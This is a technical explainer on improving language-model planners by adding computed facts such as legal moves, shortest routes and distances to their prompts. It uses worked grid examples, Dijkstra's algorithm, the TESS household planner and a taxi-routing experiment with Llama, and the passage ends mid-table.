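# Grounding language-model planners with computed facts such as shortest paths: what it fixes and what it cannot

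## Putting computed facts into a language model's prompt

Researchers use language models to choose actions, such as the next move in a board game, the next street for a taxi, or the next job for a kitchen robot. A language model used this way is a planner. It may choose one action at a time or write a sequence of actions towards a goal.

Language-model planners often choose actions that their world does not allow. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) attributes 78% of the losses of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in a Kaggle chess competition to illegal moves. Even the newest models still struggle to act in simple worlds. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models puzzles to solve move by move from pictures, such as turning pipe segments until they connect. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49.8% of them.

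One remedy is to change the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, without changing the model itself. Ordinary software, such as a route finder, works out a true statement about the environment, called a computed fact, and adds it to the prompt. Grounding means supplying computed facts so that the planner's choices are based on the actual environment rather than on the model's guess.

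### The agent loop

A language-model planner interacts with its environment, which may be a game, a simulator or a real building, only through a program. The program describes the environment's current state in text, including details such as where the agent stands, which doors are open and what lies on the table. The model reads the text and names an action. The program then passes the action to the environment, which executes or rejects it, and the cycle repeats from the resulting state.

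In the loop Ge and colleagues describe, the environment is in state *s*<sub>t</sub> at step *t*, and software renders an observation *o*<sub>t</sub> = render(*s*<sub>t</sub>). The model chooses an action *a*<sub>t</sub> from the task instruction and the history, including *o*<sub>t</sub>. The environment then moves to a new state *s*<sub>t+1</sub>, which depends on *s*<sub>t</sub> and *a*<sub>t</sub>. The attempt succeeds if the goal condition holds at some step within a fixed budget *H*. Their render function draws pictures, whereas a text planner needs one that writes words or characters. To add a computed fact, we give the model *f*(*s*<sub>t</sub>) as well as *o*<sub>t</sub>, where *f* is software that computes something from the state.

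In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026) used plain text prompts without computed facts to have language models move a simulated robot through a grid of 19 by 21 cells. Each prompt describes the task, explains the map symbols, lists the four possible moves with a strict reply format, and shows the current and previous maps drawn in letters and dots. It leaves out older maps because longer histories led the models to wander in loops.

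*RewardFlow* (2026) distinguishes two ways a reply can fail: the program may be unable to read it as an action, or it may read an action that the current state does not permit. The consequences vary by environment. Sandfuchs and colleagues leave the robot where it is and report the move as invalid. In one of Ge and colleagues' puzzles, an illegal move changes nothing but still uses up a step, while in competitive chess it can lose the game.

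### A small map, with and without the route

Software usually stores a map as a graph, which is a set of places and a set of one-way links between them. The graph contains a link from *i* to *j* exactly when the agent can legally move from *i* to *j* in one action. A one-way street is one link, and an ordinary corridor is two, one in each direction.

Take a grid of twelve cells, two of them walls. A prompt for it could look like this:

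```
 1   2   3
 4   5   6
 7   8   9
10  11  12

Cells 5 and 8 are walls. You are in cell 7. The goal is cell 9.
On each turn you may move one cell up, down, left or right.
Never move into a wall.
Reply with the number of the next cell.
```

As a graph, this map has ten places and twenty links, which form a ring around the wall. From cell 7 there are two legal moves, to 4 and to 10. A model that heads straight for the goal replies "8", which is a wall. Now a route finder adds one line to the prompt:

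```
Shortest route to the goal: 7, 10, 11, 12, 9 (4 moves)
```

The prompt now contains the correct reply, "10", but the model can still give an illegal one. It may answer "9", the end of the route, although no link runs from 7 to 9. In *Data-Efficient Multi-Agent Spatial Planning with LLMs*, Su, Walsman and colleagues (2025) recorded this error in a taxi-routing experiment, where a model wrote out a route and then named its endpoint as the next stop.

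The first prompt already contained everything needed to find the route, so the extra line adds no information about the map. It spares the model from deriving the route, which can take a lot of reasoning. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used a similar grid prompt with GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, and had to set its reasoning effort to low because the model otherwise did not finish reasoning about large or crowded grids, even with an allowance of 10,000 tokens (word fragments). Stating a rule in the prompt also doesn't guarantee that the model applies it. The prompt used by Sandfuchs and colleagues forbade stepping onto a wall under any circumstances, but most of the open-weight models they tested (models whose parameters anyone can download) kept bumping into walls.

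### Is the move legal, useful, efficient and safe?

Someone judging a planner's choice can ask four separate questions about it, and the grid is enough to distinguish them. The distance *d*(*v*) is the smallest number of moves from cell *v* to the goal, so *d*(7) = 4.

1. Is it legal? A move from *u* to *v* is legal if the graph has a link from *u* to *v*. Replies "8" and "9" both fail here, and it does not help "9" that it names the goal itself.
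2. Does it lead to the goal? One move rarely reaches the goal, so the test is whether the goal stays within reach, which means that *d*(*v*) is finite. The move to 4 passes. If cell 4 were a pit with no links leading out, the move into it would still be legal, and the agent would never arrive.
3. Is it efficient? On a map where every move costs the same, an efficient move brings the goal one step nearer: *d*(*v*) = *d*(*u*) − 1. The move to 10 does this. The move to 4 leads all the way round the ring and makes the trip six moves long instead of four.
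4. Is it safe? Suppose the agent is a heavy robot and somebody is kneeling in cell 10 to mend a pipe. The move to 10 is legal, leads to the goal and is efficient, and it is an unsafe choice.

Real planners can also do well on one measure and badly on another. Sandfuchs and colleagues score arrival, path length and collisions separately. On their middle map, GPT-5 reached the goal in every attempt but took 48 steps on average, while the best path takes 25. Some of the extra steps came from not knowing the map, since the robot sees only nearby cells until it explores further. GPT-5-mini was one of only three models with few or no collisions in the navigation task, so nearly all its moves were legal, but on the same map it never reached the goal within the 400 steps allowed.

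Ge and colleagues classified 175 failed planning attempts from each of two models by cause. Breaking the environment's rules was the most common cause for InternVL3.5-241B, an open-weight model, at 29.1% of its failures. It accounted for 0.6% of failures for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose most common fault was a poor choice of action, at 41.1%. Each failure received only one label, the earliest cause in a fixed order, so some illegal moves may have been counted as misreadings of the picture. Even so, the two models need different facts. A list of legal moves targets InternVL's most common fault but would do little for Gemini's.

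If the map is correct, a shortest route answers the first three questions for one move, the next stop on the route. It doesn't answer the fourth unless the software had data on the danger and routed around it. The route also gives no information about moves that are not on it, so a planner with good reason to avoid cell 10 can't use it to assess cell 4, the move it needs. Some designs therefore supply facts about danger separately. *When to ASK* (2026) uses FrozenLake, a grid world with holes in the ice. Software reads the agent's surroundings from the grid and adds them to the prompt, which instructs the model to pick the safe move that ends nearest to the goal.

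If software can compute the whole route, it could also steer the agent, and in a twelve-cell grid it should. The reason to keep a language model is to handle the parts of a task that the graph does not contain, such as what a person meant by a vague request, which of several goals matters most, or how heavy rain will affect traffic. Sandfuchs and colleagues similarly would leave path-finding to classical algorithms, which also use less energy, and give the model the occasional, more abstract decisions.

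### Hint, filter and check

A computed fact can reach the decision before the model chooses, through the choice on offer, or after the model has answered.

A hint, like the route line above, is a computed fact that appears only as text in the prompt, so the model can ignore it. Hints are easy to add, work with any model that reads text, and can provide facts that should inform a decision without dictating it, such as the distance to each of several goals.

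A filter restricts the options the model can choose from. If software computes that only 4 and 10 are legal from cell 7, the surrounding program lets the model choose only between those two, so it cannot choose 9. The program might ask the model to rank the two legal moves, or read the probability the model assigns to each. If the program lists the legal moves in the prompt but still accepts any answer, the list is a hint rather than a filter.

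With a check, the model can give any answer, and software tests it before acting on it. If the model replies "9" and the program finds no link from 7 to 9, the program sends the reply back and requests another. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) includes such a check for a small grid world with keys and doors. Its messages explain why an action was rejected, as in "You cannot go forward because there is a wall in the way." A rejected action does not count as a step, but an error that the check does not cover reaches the environment, which reports that nothing happened and counts the step.

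Lou and colleagues describe three versions of the "harness", the program that connects a model to its task. In the filter version, code generates the legal moves and the model ranks them. In the check version, the model proposes a move, code verifies it, and if it is illegal, the harness prompts the model again with a warning. In the third version, code chooses the action without using the model during play.

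That last version takes filtering to its limit. A filter for legality leaves the planner a choice between cells 4 and 10, but one that admits only the next stop on the shortest route leaves only cell 10, so the planner has nothing to decide. Filters and checks both enforce facts, so they suit facts that every good choice must respect, such as which moves are legal. A shortest route usually works better as a hint, because there may be a good reason to go another way.

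### Two origins in 2022

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, presented SayCan, a system for a mobile robot in an office kitchen. A language model prompted about a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner, whether or not the kitchen has one. SayCan gave the model a fixed list of skills, such as "pick up the sponge", and the model assigned each a probability of being a sensible next step for the instruction. A second component, the value function, used the robot's camera image to estimate the probability that each skill would succeed at that moment. The system multiplied the two probabilities and executed the skill with the highest product, so "pick up the apple" scored low when no apple was in view. Over 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, human raters judged 84% of the plans correct, and the robot carried out 74% of the instructions. Without the value function,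 the share of correct plans fell to 67%, and on the eleven instructions that tested awareness of the robot's current situation it fell from 64% to 18%. The value function's estimates affected the ranking of skills but never entered the prompt as text. They were learned from the robot's experience rather than computed exactly, and Ahn and colleagues trace 35% of the system's errors to them. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Inner Monologue*, fed results from the environment back to the model in words and reported that robots completed significantly more instructions.

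An early example of such a hint appears in *Mind's Eye* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, October 2022), which tested language models on 39 kinds of physics question, such as which of two baseballs lands first if one is heavier. A small model translated each question into code for MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and a program wrote the simulated outcome into the prompt after the word "Hints:". With no worked examples in the prompt, the hint raised GPT-3's accuracy from 24.0% to 51.9%; with five examples, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 84.2%. When Liu and colleagues deliberately supplied false simulation results, accuracy was 24.6% without examples and 39.6% with them, about the same as with no hint. A correct hint did not ensure a correct answer, since GPT-3 without examples still got nearly half the questions wrong. The test also involved answering questions rather than acting in a world, and the baseball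 hint, that both balls take the same time to fall, nearly stated the answer. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) found that models make better use of short labelled events, such as a ball rolling over an obstacle, than of a simulator's raw output.

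## Choosing and computing the facts

The program that computes a route for the prompt can be very short. If every move on the map counts equally, it would normally use breadth-first search, which starts at one place and finds the places one move away, then those two moves away, and so on until it finds no new ones.

For a planner, the most useful starting point is the goal. On the twelve-cell grid, with walls in cells 5 and 8 and the goal in cell 9, the search produces these layers:

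```
distance 0:   9
distance 1:   6, 12
distance 2:   3, 11
distance 3:   2, 10
distance 4:   1, 7
distance 5:   4
```

To build a layer, the program takes each cell in the previous layer, finds the cells that link to it, and keeps those it has not recorded yet. Cell 12, for example, has two neighbours, 9 and 11. Cell 9 already has distance 0, so only 11 is new, and it gets distance 2. A recorded distance never needs correcting, because a shorter route would have put the cell in an earlier layer. From cell 7, at distance 4, the agent can reach 9 by moving to a cell with a lower distance at each step. This takes it through 10, 11 and 12, which is the route in the earlier prompt.

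Searching from the goal means following each link backwards, which matters on maps with one-way streets. The University of Illinois lecture notes *Breadth First Search, Dijkstra’s Algorithm for Shortest Paths* (2015) recommend reversing the graph this way to find the shortest paths from every place to a single destination. One search then gives *d*(*v*) for every cell *v*. The program doesn't have to search again as the agent moves, unless the goal or the map changes.

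The program records each place once and follows each link once, so its running time is O(*n* + *m*) for *n* places and *m* links, growing in proportion to the size of the map. The grid has ten places and twenty links, so the search takes a few dozen elementary operations.

### When some moves cost more than others

Breadth-first search counts moves, so it can't allow for a move that is slow or dangerous. Here is a taller grid, in which # is a wall:

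```
 1   2   3
 4   #   6
 7   #   9
10   #  12
13  14  15
```

The agent is in cell 10, the goal is cell 12, and cell 14 is icy. The direct route (10, 13, 14, 15, 12) takes 4 steps and crosses the ice. The detour (10, 7, 4, 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, 12) takes 8 steps and avoids it.

Give each step a weight of 1, and add a penalty *p* for stepping into cell 14. The direct route then totals 4 + *p* and the detour totals 8, so the detour is shorter only when *p* exceeds 4. The software correctly returns the direct route when *p* = 2 and the detour when *p* = 10. A "shortest path" is therefore shortest only relative to the weights that somebody chose. Red Blob Games' *Amit’s A\* Pages* (1997), a guide for game programmers, lists fuel, time, distance, equipment and money among the quantities that a path might minimise.

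The programmer can set *p* by estimating the harm. If crossing the ice carries a 1% chance of damage as bad as 1,000 extra steps, the expected harm equals 10 extra steps, so *p* = 10 and the agent should go round. If no agent may ever cross the cell, the programmer can instead delete the links into it. If a fallen shelf then blocks the detour, the software reports that no route exists, whereas a penalty of 10 would let it send the agent over the ice. Either setting constrains the route finder but not a planner that receives the route as a hint.

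Dijkstra's algorithm, published in 1959, finds the routes with the lowest total weight when links have different weights. It keeps a provisional total for every place. At each step it picks the place with the lowest provisional total, makes that total final, and checks whether going through that place would give any neighbour a lower total. The run below starts at the goal and follows links backwards. It uses *p* = 10, so a link into cell 14 has weight 11 and every other link has weight 1.

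| Cell made final | Cost to the goal | Effect on neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 9 and 15 get cost 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 6 gets cost 2 |
| 15 | 1 | 14 gets cost 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 gets cost 3 |
| 14 | 2 | 13 gets cost 2 + 11 = 13 |
| 3, 2, 1, 4, 7 in turn | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 10 ends up with cost 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 13 drops from 13 to 9 |
| 13 | 9 | none |

Cell 14 has a low cost because an agent already standing there has already incurred the penalty. Cell 13 first gets a cost of 13, for crossing the ice, and later 9, for turning back and taking the detour. The method works because no link has a negative cost, so a route through a place with a higher provisional cost can't later turn out to have a lower total cost. A programmer who wants to reward the agent for visiting a cell therefore can't simply give that cell a negative cost.

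Finding the lowest provisional cost at each step takes extra time. According to the Illinois notes, Dijkstra's algorithm runs in O((*m* + *n*) log *n*) with an ordinary heap, a data structure that keeps the smallest item at hand, and in O(*m* + *n* log *n*) with a more elaborate one. *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (2025) presents an O(*m* log<sup>2/3</sup> *n*) algorithm, the first to beat Dijkstra's bound on directed graphs with few links per place. For undirected graphs, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) presents an algorithm whose expected running time is close to linear.

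A planner rarely needs these refinements, because routes are already quick to compute. Reif and Neumann (2026), in *Nav-Index*, built a database index that processes the Earth's road network in less than 68 minutes and then answers shortest-path queries on it in milliseconds. It is harder to decide which facts to compute and whether the map behind them is right.

### What each kind of fact rules out

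The same map can yield several kinds of fact. The examples in this table use the twelve-cell grid, with the agent in cell 7 and the goal in cell 9.

| Fact | Example | Choices it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal actions | "You can move to 4 or 10." | Illegal moves, such as 8 or 9 | Which legal move is better |
| Next hop | "The next cell on the shortest route is 10." | Every other move, if efficiency is all that matters | How bad the other moves are |
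| Distance after each action | "From 4 the goal is 5 moves away, from 10 it is 3." | Detours that look like short cuts | Whether the shorter way is safe |
| Dead-end test | "You can still reach the goal from 4 and from 10." | Moves that put the goal out of reach | How long each way takes |
| Simulated outcome | "If you move to 10, you will hit the person kneeling there." | Moves with bad effects that the simulator covers | Effects that the simulator omits |

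A list of legal actions takes the least computation of these, since the program only has to look up the links that leave the current cell. It doesn't require a goal, so it also suits tasks without a precisely defined one.

One search from the goal gives the remaining distance after each action, which takes no more computation than finding the route. Two of the other facts follow from these distances. On a map where all moves have equal length, the next hop is the action with the smallest remaining distance, and a dead end is an action with an infinite one. Unlike the route, the distances also show how much longer another way would be. For example, avoiding the person in cell 10 takes two extra moves.

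Dead ends are harder to compute when the world contains objects as well as places. If a key works only once and the agent uses it on the wrong door, the agent can no longer finish, even though the corridors haven't changed. To detect this, the software has to search a graph in which each node is a complete situation, including the agent's position, whether it holds the key, and which doors are open. With ten cells, one key and two doors, there are up to 10 × 2 × 4 = 80 situations. With ten doors there are up to 20,480, because each additional door doubles the number. The legal actions in any one situation are still easy to list.

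Simulating outcomes requires rules that predict the effect of each action. Where nobody has written such rules, a language model can try to make the predictions itself, as in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2026). The paper's agent plays a task repeatedly, and after each attempt the model writes down short facts, such as the position of a hole in FrozenLake. A program then replays the attempt and keeps a fact only if it improves the model's predictions of the next step. The agent also drops facts that the next attempt contradicts. Before each move, the model looks ahead by proposing actions, predicting their results and estimating how good those results are.

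On a 4 by 4 FrozenLake, a standard agent that reasons and acts without stored facts collected a total reward of −265.2 over 300 steps, worse than the −80.0 from random moves. Adding the learned facts raised the reward to 20.2, and adding lookahead as well raised it to 31.8, although the uncertainty ranges of those two results overlap. A rival method that looked ahead without learned facts scored −56.2. But on one of three household tasks, the facts lowered the reward from 12.6 to 4.7 when the agent used them without lookahead.

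Holt and colleagues' agent learns where holes are only by falling into them. Software with access to the map can list every hole before the first attempt, so learned facts make the most sense where no map exists.

### Routes for several vehicles

With more than one agent, correct facts about each agent are not enough to make a plan. Suppose two taxis, A and B, must collect two passengers, X and Y. Taxi A is 1 minute from X and 5 from Y, and taxi B is 5 minutes from X and 7 from Y. Both taxis are closer to X, so a prompt that gives each taxi the shortest route to its nearest passenger sends both to X and leaves Y waiting.

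Listing all four distances would help but would not settle which taxi should collect which passenger. If A collects X and B collects Y, the taxis drive 8 minutes in total and the longer wait is 7 minutes. If they swap passengers, they drive 10 minutes in total and the longer wait is 5 minutes. Somebody has to decide whether total driving time or the longer wait matters more. Software can then compare the two assignments and supply the better one as another fact.

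### Errors that come from the map

A computed fact is true of the map that the software used. It is true of the world only where the two agree.

While a robot is still exploring, the software has to treat unseen cells as either free or blocked. Suppose the agent on the twelve-cell grid has not yet seen cell 11, which is in fact a third wall. If the software treats the cell as free, it recommends the usual route of 4 moves. The agent walks to 10, finds the wall, turns back and arrives after 8 moves. Going the other way from the start would have taken 6. If the software treats unseen cells as walls, it never sends the agent towards a hidden obstacle, but early in the exploration it will often report that no route exists. According to Sandfuchs and colleagues, the standard engineering practice is to recompute the route as the robot reveals more of the map.

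A map that was once complete can also become outdated. If somebody locks a door and the map still shows the link through it, the software recommends an illegal action. If the map lacks a link that exists, the agent takes a needless detour, and a filter built on that map removes a legal action from the planner's choices. Reif and Neumann's system uses its prebuilt index only for networks that do not change and computes routes on demand for others.

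The agent's position can be out of date too. If the agent has moved from cell 7 to cell 10 but the program still places it in 7, the computed next hop is 10, where the agent already is, and the list of legal actions includes cell 4, which the agent can't reach from 10 in one move. A planner can notice the error only if the prompt also contains a fresh observation to compare with these facts.

### If software can find the route, why keep the model?

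Software that can compute the route makes the language model unnecessary when the goal is a fixed place, the map is complete and only one quantity has to be minimized. A program that follows the computed route is faster and cheaper to run, and it can't misread a prompt. Sandfuchs and colleagues argue that language models can justify their energy use at scale only by outperforming classical methods or by doing what those methods cannot. Their tests don't show whether the models meet that standard, because the tests left out classical route planners that work on partial maps.

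One reason to keep the language model is that search needs information that some tasks don't provide. *TESS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists three requirements for search: the current state, the effects of each action, and a way to recognise the goal. The map provides all three on the grid, but none is given when someone asks a household robot to tidy away the frying pan. TESS, a planning system for simulated homes, uses a language model to fill these gaps and search to do the planning.

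Xu and colleagues tested it mainly in their version of VirtualHome, a simulator of apartments with an average of 437 objects each. The model first translates the instruction into conditions that software can check, such as a particular plate being clean and being on the coffee table. The robot sees only the room it is in and can't see into closed cupboards, so the model next chooses where to look until the robot has found every object named in the conditions. This search took 19.9 steps on average, compared with 66.6 for random exploration. Once for the whole experiment, the model also writes two short Python functions for each type of action, one to test whether the action is possible and one to predict its effect.

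In a test on 100 tasks, the model translated the goal correctly 94% of the time. When Xu and colleagues instead asked it after every action whether the task was complete, it judged the whole sequence correctly in 67% of tasks and read nearly 200 times as much text. So a model seems to be needed only once, at the start, to translate a vague instruction into a goal, and software can then check whether the task is complete.

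The search then looks for a sequence of actions that makes every condition true. At the first step there are 175,800 possible actions on average, because almost any object can combine with almost any other. Keeping only actions on objects that the goal mentions leaves 83. The test functions remove those that are impossible at that moment, which leaves 4. The model then uses the goal and the current state to cut these 4 to an average of 2, removing actions that make no sense, such as closing a cupboard straight after opening it.

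To decide which partial plan to extend next, TESS uses A\*, a relative of Dijkstra's algorithm that adds an estimate of the remaining cost to the cost so far. TESS's estimate is three steps for every condition that is still unmet. This is only a rough guess and can be too high, so the finished plan may be longer than necessary. Xu and colleagues compared three versions with a limit of 500 search steps per task:

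| Search method | Tasks completed | Average search steps |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 64.4% | 180 |
| A\* | 78.5% | 112 |
| A\* with the model removing options | 80.0% | 55 |

The model's pruning halved the search but added only 1.5 percentage points to the success rate. Most of the improvement over breadth-first search came from the estimate, which is calculated by ordinary arithmetic from conditions the model had translated.

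TESS also did better than most methods that let a model plan directly. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, it completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks and 71.4% of a set that tended to involve more objects. ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, completed 55.2% and 21.7% with the same model interface and the same limited view. A method that gave the model a description of the entire apartment completed 75.5% and 46.0%. On unfamiliar types of task, TESS had no advantage, completing 74.7% against 75.0% for another method that had a full view of the apartment. In ALFWorld, a second household simulator, TESS completed 96.4% of tasks in familiar rooms and 98.5% in unfamiliar ones, while the best competing method completed 93.6% and 91.8%. Current models are well ahead of GPT-4.1 and may lose less by planning directly.

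These results answer the objection for vague goals and for choices that depend on what things mean, such as where people keep a hair dryer. TESS does not deal with competing objectives, which are another reason to keep a model. An instruction like "hurry, but don't risk the robot" contains no value for the ice penalty *p*. A model can suggest one, or it can choose between the two routes if the prompt gives the length and danger of each. Nothing guarantees that it will choose well. If the operator can state the trade-off as a number, the software should use that number.

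The failures in TESS are another reason to give software every part of the task that has exact rules. Replacing the model's translations with the correct goals raised the success rate from 80.0% to 82.0%. Also replacing the action functions it wrote with the simulator's true rules raised the rate to 92.5%, and then removing the limit on search steps raised it to 100%. The model's functions were mostly right but missed special cases, such as that a robot with both hands full can't operate anything else, or that a dishwasher won't open while it is running.

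Mistranslated goals were rarer, but search can't repair them. When instructed to grab two objects and make sure both are inside a container, the model sometimes produced a goal that also required the robot to be holding the objects at the end. No sequence of actions can satisfy both conditions, and TESS has no explicit way to tell an impossible task from a difficult one, so it can keep searching until it reaches its limit.

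## Taxi routing with shortest routes in the prompt

In February 2025, Su and colleagues published an experiment in which a language model steers simulated taxis through part of San Francisco, with the shortest routes to waiting passengers in its prompt. Their main model, Llama 3-8B-Instruct, is a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger, so its error rates don't predict how often a current model would go wrong. The experiment is still useful because it measures passengers' waiting times separately from impossible moves and tests several ways to reduce both.

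### The streets, the taxis and the prompt

The map covers a 400-metre square and has 42 intersections and 125 one-way links. Three taxis drive on it for 60 steps. Each link takes one minute to drive, so a run lasts an hour. Passengers appear at times and places that the taxis don't know in advance. At each step, an idle taxi can move to a neighbouring intersection, stay where it is or pick up a passenger. A taxi with a passenger automatically follows the shortest route to the destination.

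The score for a run is the total time that passengers spend waiting, so lower is better. It is the sum over all steps of *g*<sub>k</sub>, the number of passengers still waiting at step *k*. For example, one passenger who waits three minutes and another who waits five add 8 to the score. Su and colleagues used 20 test scenarios at each of three levels of demand (low, medium and high), and each scenario had a fixed sequence of requests.

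The first part of the prompt lists every intersection by an identification number, with its longitude and latitude, and then every link, the goal and the rules. The second part gives the position of each taxi and the open requests, with the shortest route from each taxi to each request. With letters in place of the long identification numbers, one of the sample prompts contains these lines:

```
Pickup location: P
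Taxi 0 shortest route: A, P (length: 1)
Taxi 1 shortest route: B, A, P (length: 2)
Taxi 2 shortest route: B, A, P (length: 2)
```

The model handles one taxi at a time and outputs whether that taxi should pick up a passenger and which intersection it should go to next. Taxi 0 should move to P and pick up the passenger, and the rules allow it to do both in a single step.

The taxis decide in turn, and each prompt also lists the moves that the other taxis have chosen or are likely to choose, so that all three don't head for P. Deciding in turn also reduces the number of options to consider. If every taxi has four options, three taxis have 4<sup>3</sup> = 64 joint moves and ten taxis have more than a million. One at a time, three taxis have 12 options in total and ten have 40.

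### What the model added to the routes

Su and colleagues compared the model with two ordinary programs. A greedy program sends each taxi towards its closest passenger. An assignment program rematches free taxis with passengers at every step, so that two taxis don't head for the same passenger. Neither program accounts for future requests.

The table gives averages per scenario. Su and colleagues define a hallucination as a next position that is neither a neighbour of the taxi's current position nor on a route to a passenger.

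| Method | Waiting time in minutes (low / medium / high demand) | Hallucinations (low / medium / high demand) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy program | 10.16 / 34.70 / 61.28 | not applicable |
| Assignment program | 10.26 / 31.78 / 58.21 | not applicable |
| Llama, plain prompt | 8.84 / 32.75 / 56.53 | 4.37 / 3.28 / 3.58 |
| Llama, worked examples in the prompt | 9.26 / 32.06 / 57.68 | 2.58 / 3.00 / 1.79 |
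| Llama, step-by-step reasoning | 8.68 / 30.06 / 56.95 | 2.32 / 3.94 / 3.24 |
| Llama, weighing several options | 8.63 / 29.50 / 55.63 | 1.79 / 2.33 / 2.11 |
| Llama, check and re-prompt | 8.42 / 30.89 / 55.05 | 1.67 / 1.35 / 1.32 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 8.68 / 29.22 / 51.00 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The greedy program chooses by distance alone, so the gap between it and the plain prompt roughly measures what the model contributed beyond following the nearest route. Waiting times with the plain prompt were 13% lower than with the greedy program at low demand, 6% lower at medium and 8% lower at high. The plain prompt also did better than the assignment program at low and high demand, but worse at medium.

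Some of the model's advantage may come from where it sends taxis when nobody is waiting. The prompt contains no routes then, because there is no passenger to compute a route to. Su and colleagues suggest that the model tends to keep idle taxis moving between nearby intersections, which raises the chance of being close to the next passenger. They also noticed that it often chooses intersections with high identification numbers. Those numbers are unrelated to demand, so part of the gain could be luck. In one sample reply, the model sends an idle taxi to the position of the nearest other idle taxi "to reduce waiting time", although two taxis cover more of the map when they are apart.

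A smaller model, Llama 3.2-3B, did worse at every level of demand than the greedy program, which sends each taxi to its nearest passenger. Waiting times with Llama were 12.88, 37.88 and 65.89 minutes.

Su and colleagues also tried adding the weather to the prompt. In their single example, the model was told of heavy rain and assumed that travel time would increase "by 1 unit". They didn't measure the effect of adding the weather. On this map, the adjustment wouldn't change which passenger is nearest, because it would either add a minute to each one-minute link and double every route's travel time, or add one minute to every trip. Rain would affect the choice of route only if it slowed some streets more than others.

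Small differences in the table are unreliable. Su and colleagues report the plain prompt's waiting time at medium demand as 32.75 minutes in one table and 30.94 in another, and its hallucinations at low demand as 4.37 and 3.95. They describe the figures in the other table as the best from any prompting method, but the entry at medium demand should then be 29.50. Some averages also don't seem to cover all 20 scenarios. Waiting times are whole minutes, so an average over 20 scenarios must be a multiple of 0.05. The plain prompt's 8.84 is not, but it matches a total of 168 minutes over 19 scenarios.

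Results also vary a great deal between individual scenarios. In one of the two hardest, the waiting time was 187 minutes with the plain prompt and 172 with the greedy program. In the other, it was 105 minutes with the plain prompt and 121 with the greedy program.

### Re-prompting and fine-tuning

Three taxis over 60 steps make at most 180 decisions, so 4.37 hallucinations at low demand is at least 2.4% of decisions. The actual share is higher because taxis with passengers make no decisions. More demand did not lead to more hallucinations on this map.

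As in the check on the twelve-cell grid, the software reports a hallucination to the model and asks again, here up to five times. Hallucinations fell by about 60% at every level of demand, but waiting times fell by only 3% to 6%.

The gain was small partly because impossible moves were rare to begin with, and partly because a legal replacement can still be a poor choice. Worked examples in the prompt halved hallucinations at high demand, from 3.58 to 1.79, but passengers waited slightly longer. At medium demand, step-by-step reasoning increased hallucinations but shortened waits.

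Re-prompting also left more than one hallucination per scenario. A model can fail five times in a row, and Su and colleagues don't state what the taxi does then. If it stays put, a hallucination delays it by about a minute, but there might be no delay if the program guessed the intended direction.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the task. Su and colleagues produced the examples with rollout, a method that chooses a move by simulating what happens after it:

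1. Take one taxi and list its legal moves.
2. For each move, simulate many possible futures over the next ten minutes, with random new requests. A simple rule, here the assignment program, drives the taxis in these futures.
3. Choose the move with the lowest average waiting time.
4. Keep that choice fixed and repeat the procedure for the next taxi.

Software performed 2,000 simulations to choose moves this way, and the model learned to imitate the choices. Every example was therefore a legal move that also took future passengers into account. After training on 128 recorded runs, the model had no hallucinations at any level of demand. Waiting times were 11% lower than with the plain prompt at medium demand and 10% lower at high demand. Re-prompting had already removed most of the hallucinations but reduced waiting times much less, so most of the fine-tuned model's improvement probably came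 from better choices among legal moves. At low demand, its waiting time was slightly longer than with re-prompting, at 8.68 minutes against 8.42.

Su and colleagues obtained their best results by also using rollout during the test, with the fine-tuned model as the rule that drives the taxis in the simulated futures:

| Method with rollout | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy program | 8.95 | 30.74 | 52.39 |
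| Assignment program | 8.11 | 27.22 | 50.05 |
| Graph neural network | 8.23 | 27.38 | 47.32 |
| Llama, without fine-tuning | 8.89 | 29.94 | 56.63 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 7.05 | 27.12 | 47.11 |

The graph neural network, a learned model built for data in the form of graphs, held the previous record on this task. It needed 6,400 training runs for each level of demand, and the claim that the language model learns from 50 times less data is based on that figure. The fine-tuned Llama's waiting times were less than 1% shorter than the graph neural network's at medium and high demand. The assignment program with rollout, which uses no trained model, came within 0.1 minutes of the fine-tuned Llama at medium demand, though the Llama had a clearer lead at low and high demand. Su and colleagues name the language model's slow running speed as their main limitation, and they ran 200 simulations with it,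 compared with 2,000 for the other methods.

Rollout helped the ordinary programs at every level of demand, but it did little for the model without fine-tuning and made no real difference to it at high demand. Su and colleagues suspect that impossible moves in the simulated futures distort the waiting-time estimates. Checking only the move a taxi actually makes would not fix this, because the software has already used the faulty simulations to choose that move.

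The zero for fine-tuning comes only from the small map. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), models that learned shortest paths on artificial maps did well on maps they hadn't seen but consistently failed when the problems required longer paths. The taxi model's task is easier, because it names one move at a time and has the route in its prompt. Even so, anyone fine-tuning a planner on short trips should test it on long ones before removing the check.

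### Ten taxis on a larger map

Su and colleagues also tested ten taxis in a square area one kilometre across. With the plain prompt, passengers waited 10.30 minutes at low demand and 27.15 at medium, compared with 12.45 and 31.20 minutes under the assignment program. The model's lead was larger than on the small map. A version that reasons several times about each move and takes the most frequent answer reduced the waits to 8.58 and 24.20 minutes. At medium demand, this was slightly better than the assignment program with rollout, at 24.70 minutes.

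The plain prompt produced 12.95 hallucinations per scenario at low demand and 20.80 at medium. Su and colleagues conclude that the number grows in proportion to the number of taxis. Dividing by the number of taxis gives mixed support for this:

| Hallucinations per taxi, plain prompt | Low demand | Medium demand |
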